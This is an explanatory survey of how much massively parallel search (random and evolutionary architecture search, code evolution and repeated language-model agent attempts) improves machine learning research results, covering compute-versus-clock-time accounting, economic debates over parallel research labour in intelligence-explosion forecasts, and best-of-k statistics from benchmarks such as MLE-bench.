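# Returns to massively parallel search in machine learning research: architecture search, evolved algorithms and repeated agent attempts

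## What parallel search is and how its returns are measured

In machine learning research, massively parallel search means running many experiments at once and keeping whichever scores best. In the more familiar sequential approach, a researcher runs one or a few experiments and uses the results to decide what to run next. Computing clusters made parallel search practical for adjusting a model's settings, and AI agents (programs built on language models that write and run code by themselves) have since extended it to whole research tasks. The measured benefit of extra machines depends partly on whether one counts attempts, computation or waiting time.

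### An experiment as a search

Before training a neural network, practitioners have to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers, what each layer computes, and how large a correction the training algorithm makes at each step. They then train the network and measure its errors on data that the training did not use. Theory rarely predicts accurately from the settings how well a network will do, so people search for good settings mostly by trying them.

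The search space is the set of candidates a search can produce, and people usually fix it beforehand. A procedure proposes candidates from that space, an evaluator (a program or a full experiment) scores each one, and a rule decides what to keep, most often the best so far. An attempt is one complete try that ends in a scored candidate. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019) divide the subject similarly in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of methods that design neural networks automatically. They point out that building knowledge into the search space makes the search easier but also introduces human bias, because a search can't find a network outside its space. One popular space in their survey consists of 40 choices, each among a small number of inputs and building blocks, with a fixed recipe for assembling the full network from the result. Training every candidate in full gives the most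 faithful score, but it takes a lot of computation, which limits how many candidates anyone can try.

Random search is the simplest way to propose candidates. It draws each one independently, without using the scores of earlier ones, so with enough machines all of them can run at once. Lindauer and Hutter (2019) note in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* that it also keeps track of the best candidate so far, which lets a user stop at any moment and have an answer.

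Evolutionary search keeps a population of scored candidates and makes new ones by changing the better ones. In architecture search, as Elsken and colleagues describe it, each step picks a parent network from the population, makes a small change such as adding or removing a layer, trains and scores the resulting child, and adds it to the population. Many children can train in parallel, but a grandchild can't be created until its parent has been scored, however many machines are available.

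Best-of-k means running k independent attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. Random search is best-of-k where each attempt is a single draw. A language-model agent's attempt can be long, because the agent reads the task, writes code, runs it and fixes what fails before submitting. The expected best score rises with k, but each added attempt raises it by less than the one before.

The evidence on these methods comes from three kinds of work. The first, architecture search, looks for the layout of a neural network. The second evolves algorithms. Google's AutoML-Zero built learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs, which an evaluator then scores. The third and most recent uses language-model agents to attempt entire machine learning tasks, such as the prediction contests on the website Kaggle.

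### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the number of attempts or workers running at the same time. Depth is the number of steps that must run in sequence because each uses the result of the one before. Suppose a training run takes one hour on one GPU (the graphics processor that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning), and a team can pay for 64 runs. The team could arrange them in several ways.

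| Arrangement | GPUs | Depth in rounds | Clock time | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 runs at once | 64 | 1 | 1 hour | 64 GPU-hours |
| 8 rounds of 8 runs | 8 | 8 | 8 hours | 64 GPU-hours |
| 64 runs one after another | 1 | 64 | 64 hours | 64 GPU-hours |

Every row has the same number of attempts and the same compute, but the rows differ in waiting time and in how much the team knows when it makes each choice. A team that runs all 64 at once chooses every setting before seeing any results, while a team that works in rounds of eight has seen 56 results when it picks the last eight settings.

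Koch, Wujek and colleagues (2018) ran a version of this comparison on an image recognition task, reported in *Autotune*, their account of a tuning system at the software company SAS. They tried 250 random configurations as a single sample, then compared this with ten rounds of 25 in which an evolutionary method built on earlier scores. Most configurations in the first of these rounds were worse than the default settings, while most in the final round were better. The random sample showed no such trend and contained far fewer improvements. They still judged random search more efficient for someone with 250 free machines, provided that the two methods' best models were similar. They preferred the evolutionary method for users who have fewer machines or want several good models to choose from.

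For some artificial problems, theorists can say exactly how many extra reads a searcher needs to finish in fewer rounds. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing* (Huseynzade, 2025) considers a trail through k tables of m entries each, where the entry read in one table gives the position to read in the next. Following the trail takes k reads in k rounds. A searcher with only d rounds must read some tables whole, before knowing where the trail enters them, and needs at least (k − d)m + d reads. For three tables of four entries, that is 3 reads in three rounds, 6 in two rounds and 9 in one. Breadth can therefore replace depth in this problem, with each round saved requiring m − 1 extra reads.

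*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) gives a harsher case, and its main result resembles one that Arkadi Nemirovski published in 1994. The paper covers finding the lowest point of bowl-shaped functions that may have sharp creases, in n dimensions. For the worst such functions, testing a very large number of points per round (any polynomial in n) converges no faster than testing one, as long as there are fewer than roughly the cube root of n rounds. Either way, the error after r rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. A real tuning problem may benefit much more from breadth, but these worst cases rule out any general exchange rate between breadth and depth.

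### Attempts, compute and clock time

A claim that a search "scales" usually rests on a graph with the score on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis may show the number of attempts, total compute or clock time. The same search can look efficient on one of these graphs and wasteful on another.

Plotting score against attempts shows how much each attempt contributes. Sequential search tends to do well on this measure, since every choice can draw on all earlier results. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, worked out the disadvantage of parallel search for a method that keeps a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings. With M workers, the method must often choose a new setting while up to M − 1 results are still outstanding. Their upper bound on the expected gap to the best possible score after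 n evaluations is larger for the parallel version by a factor of √ξ, where ξ reflects how much the outstanding results could have revealed. A suitable set of opening evaluations keeps that factor constant, so n evaluations spread over M workers are almost as good as n in sequence. When they fixed the time instead of n, the parallel version that gives each worker a new job as soon as it is free did better than sequential search, because it completes many more evaluations before the deadline.

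The number of attempts is a poor measure of compute because attempts differ in size. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, includes a test that gave each search 20 GPU-hours to find the smallest model that predicts text to within a set error. That budget allowed 60 attempts with 20 minutes of training per candidate, but only 12 with 100 minutes, a fivefold difference for the same compute. The 60 short attempts found the smaller model, with 123,272 parameters, though it barely met the threshold. The 12 long ones ended with a model of 7.9 million parameters that predicted text far better. Because model quality varied along with training time, the test doesn't show which split is best. Counting iterations has the same weakness. *Auto-Alpha* (2026), on automated research in finance, notes that K lines of work with T iterations each nominally total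 KT iterations, but failed runs, data handling and calls to the language model can make the actual resource use quite different.

Sequential work can even cost more than parallel work. *CHART* (2026) reports a test of agents that answer questions by searching the web, with about 25 searches allowed per question. One agent issued a single search per turn, and the other issued about four. The parallel agent needed less than a quarter as many turns and scored 4 percentage points higher. It was also cheaper to run, because a language model rereads its growing record at every turn, and the sequential agent processed 2.5 times as much input. Each agent was trained only once, so the gain in accuracy could be partly luck, but the extra reading is a more general consequence of taking many turns.

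Measures of return differ most when one counts total compute and the other counts clock time. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) tested a method that starts many configurations on short training runs and gives more training only to the promising ones. On an easy image classification task, one worker needed nearly 400 minutes to find a good configuration, and 25 workers needed just over 40. The 25 workers were therefore about ten times as fast but used about two and a half times as much worker time, because they evaluated more than a thousand configurations when a few hundred would have been enough. On a harder search space, the search time fell from roughly 700 minutes with one worker to under 25 minutes with 25, with no increase in total worker time.

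Research agents show the same split between compute and elapsed time. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta and two British universities, included a best-of-k baseline in which eight agents, each with its own GPU, started afresh after every submission and shared nothing. After 24 hours, the baseline's best submissions averaged percentile 64.0 on the human leaderboards of 30 Kaggle contests. A single-GPU run that evolved its earlier solutions reached 63.5 after 72 hours. The standard errors are above three points, so those scores are indistinguishable. The eight agents used 192 GPU-hours and the single GPU used 72, so the parallel search looks less efficient in compute, but it took a third of the time.

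Reports of large speedups often leave out the compute used. The makers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for launching cloud jobs, gave a coding agent 16 GPUs and had it improve a small language model's training script through five-minute experiments. By their account, it reached in about 8 hours what a simulated one-GPU baseline reached in about 72. That is nine times faster in elapsed time, but it took 128 GPU-hours rather than 72. The number of experiments was about the same, since the 16 GPUs produced about 700 valid results and one GPU can run about ten experiments an hour, or 720 in 72 hours. They also argue that running experiments in parallel changed how the agent searched, because it could test six model widths in one wave and see the trend at once. That may well be true, but with roughly equal numbers of experiments, the comparison looks more like a measurement of throughput, and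 they do not describe how they simulated the baseline.

Clock time can also be misleading. *PrimeScientist* (2026), which describes an agent that allocates effort among lines of research, reports elapsed time separately from attempts and from the text its model processes. Over 12 searches per method, the agent took a mean of 32 minutes, compared with 42 for a simpler agent, but the median was 34 minutes for both. Presumably a few slow searches account for the difference in means, and the typical user would have waited just as long with either agent.

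### People as the comparison

Parallel search is naturally compared with human-guided iteration, in which a person reads the result of each experiment and decides what to try next or how to restate the problem. To compare the two fairly, researchers have to fix compute, clock time or money, and say which. At equal compute, the person has an advantage because their salary isn't counted. At equal clock time, the machines have the advantage because they can finish hundreds of runs while a researcher thinks about ten. Equal spending accounts for both salary and compute, but the result then depends on wages and chip prices. SkyPilot's makers put the cost of their whole session at under $300, which would pay for perhaps a few hours of a machine learning researcher's time.

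Lindauer and Hutter's rules for comparing automated methods carry over fairly well to parallel search. They ask researchers to report the score as a function of compute, to give random search as much time as the methods it is compared with, and to count k parallel searches as k times the compute of one. They also ask researchers to count the time spent tuning the search method, since otherwise manual work has only moved to a step that no one measures. The time people spend choosing the search space and writing the evaluator should be counted too. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that the same agents and tools score higher under best-of-k than in a single attempt, so without a fixed budget, a gain that looks like better design may only reflect more search.

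Equal compute may also be the wrong basis of comparison for a particular user. Researchers sometimes give random search twice as many attempts as a more sophisticated method, to test whether the sophistication is worthwhile. Koch and colleagues objected that on their cluster, which could train 19 models at a time, doubling the attempts doubled the wait. Someone with 4,000 machines could run all the extra attempts at once without waiting longer.

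These distinctions matter more as agents take over research work, because copying an agent is much easier than shortening a chain of experiments. Andrej Karpathy wrote the script-improving setup that SkyPilot's makers used. He built it for one agent on a single path, but according to Fortune (2026), he wants the next version to resemble a research community, with many agents exploring in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out that more compute allows more streams of experiments at once, but shortening any one stream takes new technology such as faster chips. He writes that researchers have barely studied how limiting this is. He suggests giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently,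 and measuring how far each population gets in a fixed time.

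## Three views of what breadth can replace

Researchers disagree about how far many simultaneous attempts can replace experiments that each build on the last. Some expect the gains from adding parallel attempts to run out soon, because parts of research have to happen in order and because large numbers of workers repeat one another's work. Others expect the gains to continue wherever a program can score results with little compute, and they suspect that many reported plateaus only reflect small budgets. Still others think the number of attempts matters less than the search space, the evaluator and whether results are shared across attempts. These positions overlap. The pessimistic one comes largely from economics, where economists ask how much a bigger research workforce would speed up research as a whole.

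### The case that breadth soon runs out

Trammell starts from a difference between producing goods and producing knowledge. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least do the same thing twice and get twice the output. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because ideas are nonrival, which means any number of people can use the same one at once. Two teams that write down the same algorithm have produced little more than one team would have. Extra researchers therefore help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do these simultaneously and combine the results. Best-of-k has the same weakness, since ten agents that submit identical solutions score no higher than one.

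His second premise is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some steps can't start until others finish. He gives the example of a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. They won't manage it in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers they hire, because the engineers have to find, install and test each improvement, and a doubling will probably take several rounds. In machine learning, a training run is a long chain of calculations, each starting from the previous one's result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from universities, AI companies and policy institutes, notes that such runs can take three months or more.

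Trammell also answers the objection that with enough chips one could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. This rules out exhaustive search, but random and evolutionary search try only some of the possibilities, so for them the argument has to rest on its other premises.

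The third premise concerns coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results, spread out over promising directions and combine what they find. At any given time, existing methods can coordinate only a finite number of them well enough to keep them useful. Trammell expects AI agents to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. This might greatly increase the number who can work together, but he expects such a jump to happen only once. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

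The ceiling can rise with better "parallelization technology", Trammell's term for whatever lets people or agents divide, coordinate and recombine research. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example, and an accurate simulator that let the factory's engineers test many changes at once would be another. The effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the technology for using them together. Trammell thinks researchers and equipment have usually been scarcer, but that this could change if AI made researchers abundant.

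He applies this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and each advance makes the next one come sooner. Standard models predict that progress will keep accelerating if the returns to research are high enough. Even when they are, Trammell finds that the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

| Speed at which parallelization technology improves | What happens once AI does the research |
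|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Progress accelerates as in the standard models |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | Progress still accelerates, but less quickly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may move to a faster rate, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell doesn't say which case is true. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work still takes, makes a stronger claim. It accepts that hyperparameter tuning, scaling experiments and code optimisation can run in parallel, but argues that the search for new architectures, training methods and theoretical insights can't, so adding agents wouldn't produce them any sooner. An AI system that thought 100 times faster than a person could still fit a year's insights into a few days, but the gain would come from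 speed, not breadth. The claim that more agents wouldn't help depends heavily on classing such discoveries as almost wholly novel work, which the model treats as serial. Neural architecture search tests this claim fairly directly, because it looks for new architectures by trying many in parallel.

### Counting N workers as N to the power λ

Forecasters usually express the penalty for working in parallel as an exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a common form of the equation:

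growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. N researchers achieve as much as one researcher working N^λ times as fast, so doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1 and increases it by less if λ is lower. The table shows the result for 1,000 workers.

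| λ | 1,000 workers equal one worker at | Gain from doubling the workforce | Labour used, relative to one worker doing the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times the speed | 15% | 251 times |
| 0.4 | 16 times | 32% | 63 times |
| 0.55 | 45 times | 46% | 22 times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 68% | 5.6 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 100% | the same |

The last column shows why it matters whether one compares equal time or equal labour. At 0.4, 1,000 workers finish in a day what one worker would finish in 16 days, but they use 1,000 days of labour instead of 16.

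There is little evidence for any particular value of the exponent. Tom Davidson, who studies AI forecasting at the research group Forethought, gave a median of 0.4 in an online discussion and thought the researcher Tamay Besiroglu saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Another participant objected that with an exponent of 0.4, 1,000 average researchers at OpenAI would be no better than a single average one working 16 times as fast, which seemed implausible to them. They did find it reasonable that 1,000 researchers would equal 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which follows from the same exponent. Their median was about 0.55 for the range that matters in forecasts. The two may also have been estimating different things, since Davidson's figure perhaps included the effect of limited compute, while the objector meant only the disadvantage of parallel labour.

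The objection suggests that a single exponent λ can't describe every size of workforce. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a growing population of AI researchers could take the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later recruits with work that is harder to do in parallel. λ would then fall as the workforce grew, and a value measured on a team of ten would be too optimistic for a team of 10,000.

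Forecasters who expect a large acceleration reply that AI workers would also run faster than people and might be more capable. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute. The normal company resembles a future AI company and has 4,000 researchers and a year to work. The slow company has 800 ordinary researchers and a week. The automated company has 200,000 AI researchers, all as good as the best hundred people in the world, who work 50 times as fast and so do 50 years of work in a year. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who thinks the slow company would accomplish far less than the normal one should expect the automated company to accomplish far more. Their best guess is that it would progress about 20 times as fast as the normal company.

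Their example deliberately assumes steeply diminishing returns to headcount. It implies an exponent of about 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. The first step multiplies the workforce by five and the second by 50, yet each yields only a little more than a threefold gain. In the automated company, breadth therefore contributes a factor of about three, while speed contributes a factor of 50 before any allowance for limited compute. This is a good reason to expect automated research to go faster, but it does little to show that more attempts can replace a longer sequence. Faster thinking also does not shorten the training runs an agent has to wait for.

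The value of λ is hard to infer from historical data. If technology grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation is constant, so growth in the number of researchers must exactly offset the rising difficulty. λ times the growth rate of S must then equal β times the growth rate of A. If S and A have both grown by 4% a year, λ equals β, but the record would look the same whether both were 0.4 or 0.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more detailed model, where data identify λ only jointly with other parameters, partly because the level of technology has no natural unit. Economists can still estimate the ratio λ/β, and in the standard model progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They take this as preliminary evidence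 that an explosion is possible, although they list duplicated effort and hard-to-divide research among the factors that work against it.

Those estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who have doubts about the equation itself. For any λ above zero, the equation implies that a large enough workforce can produce any rate of progress. They don't believe that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, could make infinite progress in five minutes, because the copies would still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish. They describe Trammell's alternative, in which research input R has an effect only in combination with the current level of software, A. The function they name has the standard form (aA^ρ + bR^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero. As R becomes very large, R^ρ approaches zero, so A alone sets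 the limit.

If a and b are both ½, ρ is −1 and A is 1, one unit of research input has an effect of 1, ten units have an effect of 1.8, and a thousand have an effect just under 2. Even a million units can't exceed 2. Under the usual rule with λ at 0.4, a thousand units would count as 16 and a million as 251. The two curves could look similar for small teams and differ greatly for large ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that the version with a ceiling is also harder to estimate.

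Trammell proposes an experiment with growing populations of agents and suggests using the small open-source language model NanoGPT for it. This would address the problem more directly than historical data can. Each population would have the same clock time, but total compute would presumably rise with the number of agents. The design would have to distinguish losses due to crowding from the ordinary slowdown after the easy improvements are gone. Researchers could then see at what population size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The SkyPilot session doesn't show this, because a single agent directed all 16 GPUs.

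### The case that breadth keeps paying

People who are optimistic about breadth tend to argue from experience with benchmarks. Staff at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, expected scores on their machine learning benchmark RE-Bench to level off with more attempts, but the scores kept rising, as they recall in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, on the blog joelbkr. They now suspect that many benchmarks understate what agents can do because testers don't let the agents do enough work. They define enough as continuing until the agent's score stops improving or, for readers who care about cost, until the agent has cost more than a person would for the same task.

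The METR staff think recent agents would do much better on three benchmarks with larger budgets. PostTrainBench allows an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a language model that has had only its initial training. The agents the staff mention typically stopped after two to four hours, but longer runs tended to score higher. On PaperBench, where the task is to reproduce published machine learning research, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. A WeirdML task might take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while an agent spends a few dollars at most.

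These examples show that agents had room to do more work, but they don't quite show that breadth improves results. An agent that stops after three of its ten hours could use the rest to start again or to improve what it already has, and only starting again adds an attempt. Better agents may also work for longer, which could explain the link between longer runs and higher scores. RE-Bench is a more direct test of breadth, since METR varied the number of attempts and its agents could see their scores as they worked. The METR staff say they don't yet know where the limits are, though they expect extra spending to work best on large projects that divide into parts and on experiments where it helps to try many cheap options.

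The gains can also continue while becoming very expensive. A reader of the METR post argued that best-of-k should give logarithmic returns at best, and probably somewhat worse. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of the number of attempts adds the same amount to the score. If a doubling adds one point, about 1,000 attempts gain ten points over a single attempt, and gaining another ten takes about a million attempts in total. Plotted against the number of doublings, the score would rise in a straight line. An optimist who said the score was still rising and a sceptic who said no one would pay for the next improvement could both be right.

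A more ambitious claim is that search can make up for a shortage of researchers. In the comments on the *Slow corporations* post, one person imagined that compute had grown as it did, but that no one could run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition network. The commenter thought extra compute would plausibly have stopped helping, because there wouldn't have been enough people to plan so many small experiments. Another replied that researchers could have searched a very large space automatically or used evolutionary methods, and a participant agreed that this would change things. A further commenter discussed Greenblatt and Lifland's company that has a week to work and 625,000 GPUs for each researcher, and argued that a field that had grown up under such conditions would have put far more effort into automated tuning and much less into human planning. On this account,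 how much breadth can replace depends partly on what laboratories have had reason to automate.

All of this assumes trustworthy scores that take little compute to obtain, which are hard to get for some of the most valuable questions in AI. Another participant in that discussion objected that many ideas look promising in small experiments but fail or even do harm in large ones, and guessed that companies test new training algorithms at no less than about a hundredth of the final scale. If so, 100 such tests would use at least as much compute as the final training run. The same participant quoted the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who said he had plenty of ideas but found it hard to choose among them on imperfect evidence. Generating more proposals wouldn't improve that evidence. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on small experiments mixed. They say these experiments may reveal little about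 very large models, but that researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones and more research might improve those predictions.

### The case that the setup matters more

The remaining view is that further progress depends more on the search space, the knowledge people put into the prompt and the method of evaluation than on the search procedure. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) state this view most clearly in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They reached it after finding that very simple sampling methods matched or beat more elaborate systems for code evolution, the family of methods that includes AlphaEvolve. People usually design the search space, prompt and evaluation by hand, and the search does not change them.

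The best example from Gideoni and colleagues is the uncertainty inequality, a problem in mathematical analysis where the aim is to lower a number. AlphaEvolve and all three methods they tested lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then restated the problem so that it was easier to optimise and covered a larger class of functions. With the same budget of $20 per method, the three methods all reached 0.3482. Restating the problem lowered the number by about 0.004, compared with about 0.0002 from searching within the original statement.

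AlphaEvolve probably had a budget much larger than $20, but it stopped at the same value as the others. This weakens the objection an optimist about breadth might make, that $20 is too little. The old search space seems to have set the limit, in which case further attempts within it would have gained almost nothing. One problem can't show how common such limits are, but it shows how one could mistake the limit of a search space for the limit of what breadth can achieve.

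Prompts can also change how many attempts a search needs. In a test of packing circles into a square, one code evolution system matched its best published result in all three runs when its prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three runs with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but an experimenter who compared two methods and gave the hints to only one could easily mistake the benefit of the expert's knowledge for a better search procedure.

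The evaluator has a similar influence, because a search with a noisy evaluator keeps candidates that were merely lucky. It is less clear whether attempts should share their results, even among people who emphasise the setup. Trammell's account of coordination gives a reason to expect sharing to help, since agents that can read one another's logs can avoid repeating failures. But one of Gideoni and colleagues' successful baselines draws every program independently. Sharing could also make attempts more alike, which would be a drawback when the agents already have the same habits.

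AI systems may increasingly take over designing the setup. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They also cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. If agents can restate a problem as usefully as Gideoni and colleagues did, breadth could also help find better search spaces. For now, the results of code evolution mostly show what search can do after people have chosen a good search space.

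### Four questions that divide the views

The most basic disagreement is over how fast the best result from k independent attempts improves as k grows. Sceptics expect the curve to flatten early, especially on tasks with a long chain of necessary steps. Optimists expect it to keep rising with each doubling of k, at least where scoring takes little compute. Those who emphasise the setup treat a plateau as a reason to change the search space before running more attempts. A useful test therefore has to vary k over a wide range and report how much compute each gain required.

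People also disagree about whether building on earlier results works better than sampling afresh with the same compute. If fresh samples do just as well, a laboratory with enough machines can run them all at once without getting worse results. If building on earlier results works better, some of the benefit comes from running experiments in sequence.

Any benefit from breadth also depends on being able to identify the best solution. A thousand attempts may well contain an excellent solution that ten would have missed, but they also contain more mediocre ones with lucky scores. The optimistic case is strongest where the evaluator is exact, such as a program that checks whether circles overlap, and much weaker where a small experiment stands in for a larger one.

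Whether a result shows that breadth can replace human judgement also depends on who supplied the search space. If people spent months deciding which choices to include, a search that finishes overnight has replaced only the last part of their work. A search that started from a vague goal and formulated the problem itself would be much stronger evidence.

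## How fast the best of k independent attempts improves

Taking the best of k independent attempts is the simplest form of parallel search, and its returns follow from the distribution of the agent's scores across attempts. With one attempt, the expected score is the agent's average. How fast the expected best score rises with more attempts, and whether it levels off, depends on how often an attempt scores exceptionally well.

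### The expected maximum

Let F(x) be the chance that one attempt scores x or less. The best of k attempts is x or less only if all k of them are, and for independent attempts the chance of that is F(x) multiplied by itself k times, or F(x)^k. The expected best score is the average of this new distribution. Computing it exactly usually takes numerical integration, but a rough answer comes from finding the score u that only one attempt in k exceeds:

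k × (1 − F(u)) = 1

The best of k attempts usually lands close to u. The equation involves only 1 − F, the chance of beating a high score, which statisticians call the upper tail. As k grows, u moves further into the tail, and the distribution of the agent's ordinary and bad attempts matters less.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best is then roughly

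μ + σ√(2 ln k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, derive this formula for agents that work on long tasks with automatic scoring. They also point out that it runs high. The exact gain over the mean is 1.54σ for ten attempts and 2.51σ for 100, where the formula gives 2.15σ and 3.03σ. For 1,000 attempts the exact gain is 3.24σ. Doublings lose value slowly: going from 10 attempts to 20 adds 0.33σ, and going from 100 to 200 adds 0.24σ.

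Distributions with other tails give very different curves. In an exponential distribution, the chance of beating a score falls by the same factor with every extra point. The expected best of k attempts is then σ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k), which is close to σ × (ln k + 0.58), so every doubling of k adds about 0.69σ. In a Pareto distribution, which describes quantities such as large fortunes, the chance of exceeding x falls only as x^(−α), and the expected best grows in proportion to k^(1/α). With α equal to 3, eight times as many attempts double the expected best score. If scores are instead spread evenly up to a hard limit, each doubling of k roughly halves the gap between the expected best and the limit, so further attempts soon add very little.

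The table gives the expected best score in standard deviations above the mean.

| Distribution of scores | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread up to a ceiling | 1.42 | 1.70 | 1.73 | stops at 1.73 |
| Normal | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | √(2 ln k) |
| Exponential | 1.93 | 4.19 | 6.49 | ln k |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.67 | 5.53 | 13.91 | k^(1/3) |

At ten attempts, all four distributions give results within about half a standard deviation of one another. Someone who has measured the curve only that far can't tell whether 1,000 attempts would add almost nothing or another 12 standard deviations. Doubling the gain from 1,000 attempts takes around a million attempts with exponential tails and roughly ten billion with normal tails.

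This analysis concerns variation between attempts by one agent on one task. If every copy of a model overlooks the same trick, the oversight lowers the mean μ but doesn't change the spread σ, so more attempts don't correct for it. In these terms, Trammell's worry that copies share their mistakes is a worry that σ is small.

### Estimating the curve from a pool of runs

Measuring the best of 50 attempts directly would take 50 new runs for every measurement. Researchers instead run the agent L times and average the best score over every possible group of k of those runs. Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best of one run is the mean, 5.4. Of the ten possible pairs, four have a best score of 9, three have 7, two have 5 and one has 4, which averages 7.1. The best score averages 8.0 for groups of three and 8.6 for groups of four,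 and it is 9 for the only group of five. The gains from each added run are 1.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4.

In general, with the scores sorted from v₁ (the lowest) to v_L, the estimate is

Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(L, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A run is the best of its group only when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 runs ranked below it, which is what the numerator counts. The estimate can't exceed the best score in the pool, and at k = L it rests on one run. A result that turns up once in 500 attempts would be missing from about four out of five pools of 100, so a curve estimated this way may look flat shortly before a rare success would have lifted it.

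Wang and colleagues collected about 100 independent runs of an open 27-billion-parameter model on each of 12 tasks, with each run lasting 12 hours on most tasks. We can use their data to check the bell curve against real agents, and four of the tasks show the range of results. The forecast column applies the exact normal multiplier, 2.51σ, to the mean and standard deviation they report.

| Task | Mean | σ | Normal forecast, best of 100 | Measured |
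|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the nodes of a graph | 52.1 | 11.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 62.0 | 17.9 | 106.9 | 77.3 |
| Writing a fast GPU program | 7.27 | 3.27 | 15.5 | 11.8 |
| Filling in missing mathematical proofs | 3.5 | 4.5 | 14.8 | 19.0 |

The forecast is very accurate for the first task, but for the second it exceeds the maximum possible score of 100. Wang and colleagues trace that error to failed runs, whose very low scores inflate σ without raising the best score. On the GPU task, scores cluster just below a ceiling near 12, and going from 10 attempts to 100 raised the best score by only 0.6, compared with the 3.2 expected if scores were normally distributed. On the proof task the forecast is too low, since most attempts closed almost none of the gaps and a few did much better. Across all 12 tasks, the first 50 attempts captured 81% to 100% of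 the gain from 100 attempts, close to the 90% expected from a normal distribution. On most tasks, though, a forecast from the mean and standard deviation alone overestimated the final best score.

A capable agent can also have a flat curve because its scores are consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, scored high and varied little between runs, so extra attempts added little. The gain from best-of-k is proportional to σ, so an agent that becomes more consistent benefits less from repetition even while its results improve.

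### What repeated attempts achieved on MLE-bench

The best-known measurement of repeated attempts at machine learning tasks is *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI benchmark built from 75 past Kaggle contests. Agents had up to 24 hours and one GPU for each contest, and earned a medal if their submission would have won at least bronze on the human leaderboard. The best combination tested was OpenAI's model o1-preview in AIDE, a harness that builds a tree of solutions and keeps improving the promising ones. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts.

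To find the effect of more attempts they used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a contest where c of n runs earned a medal, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain no medal. The full expression is the earlier formula for the expected best, with a medal scored as 1 and anything else as 0. For example, if 2 of 16 runs earned a medal, a group of eight has a 77% chance of including at least one. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues then averaged these chances over the 75 contests.

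With 16 runs per contest, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o's rate, with 36 runs per contest, rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, so six attempts by the weaker model won about as many medals as one by the stronger.

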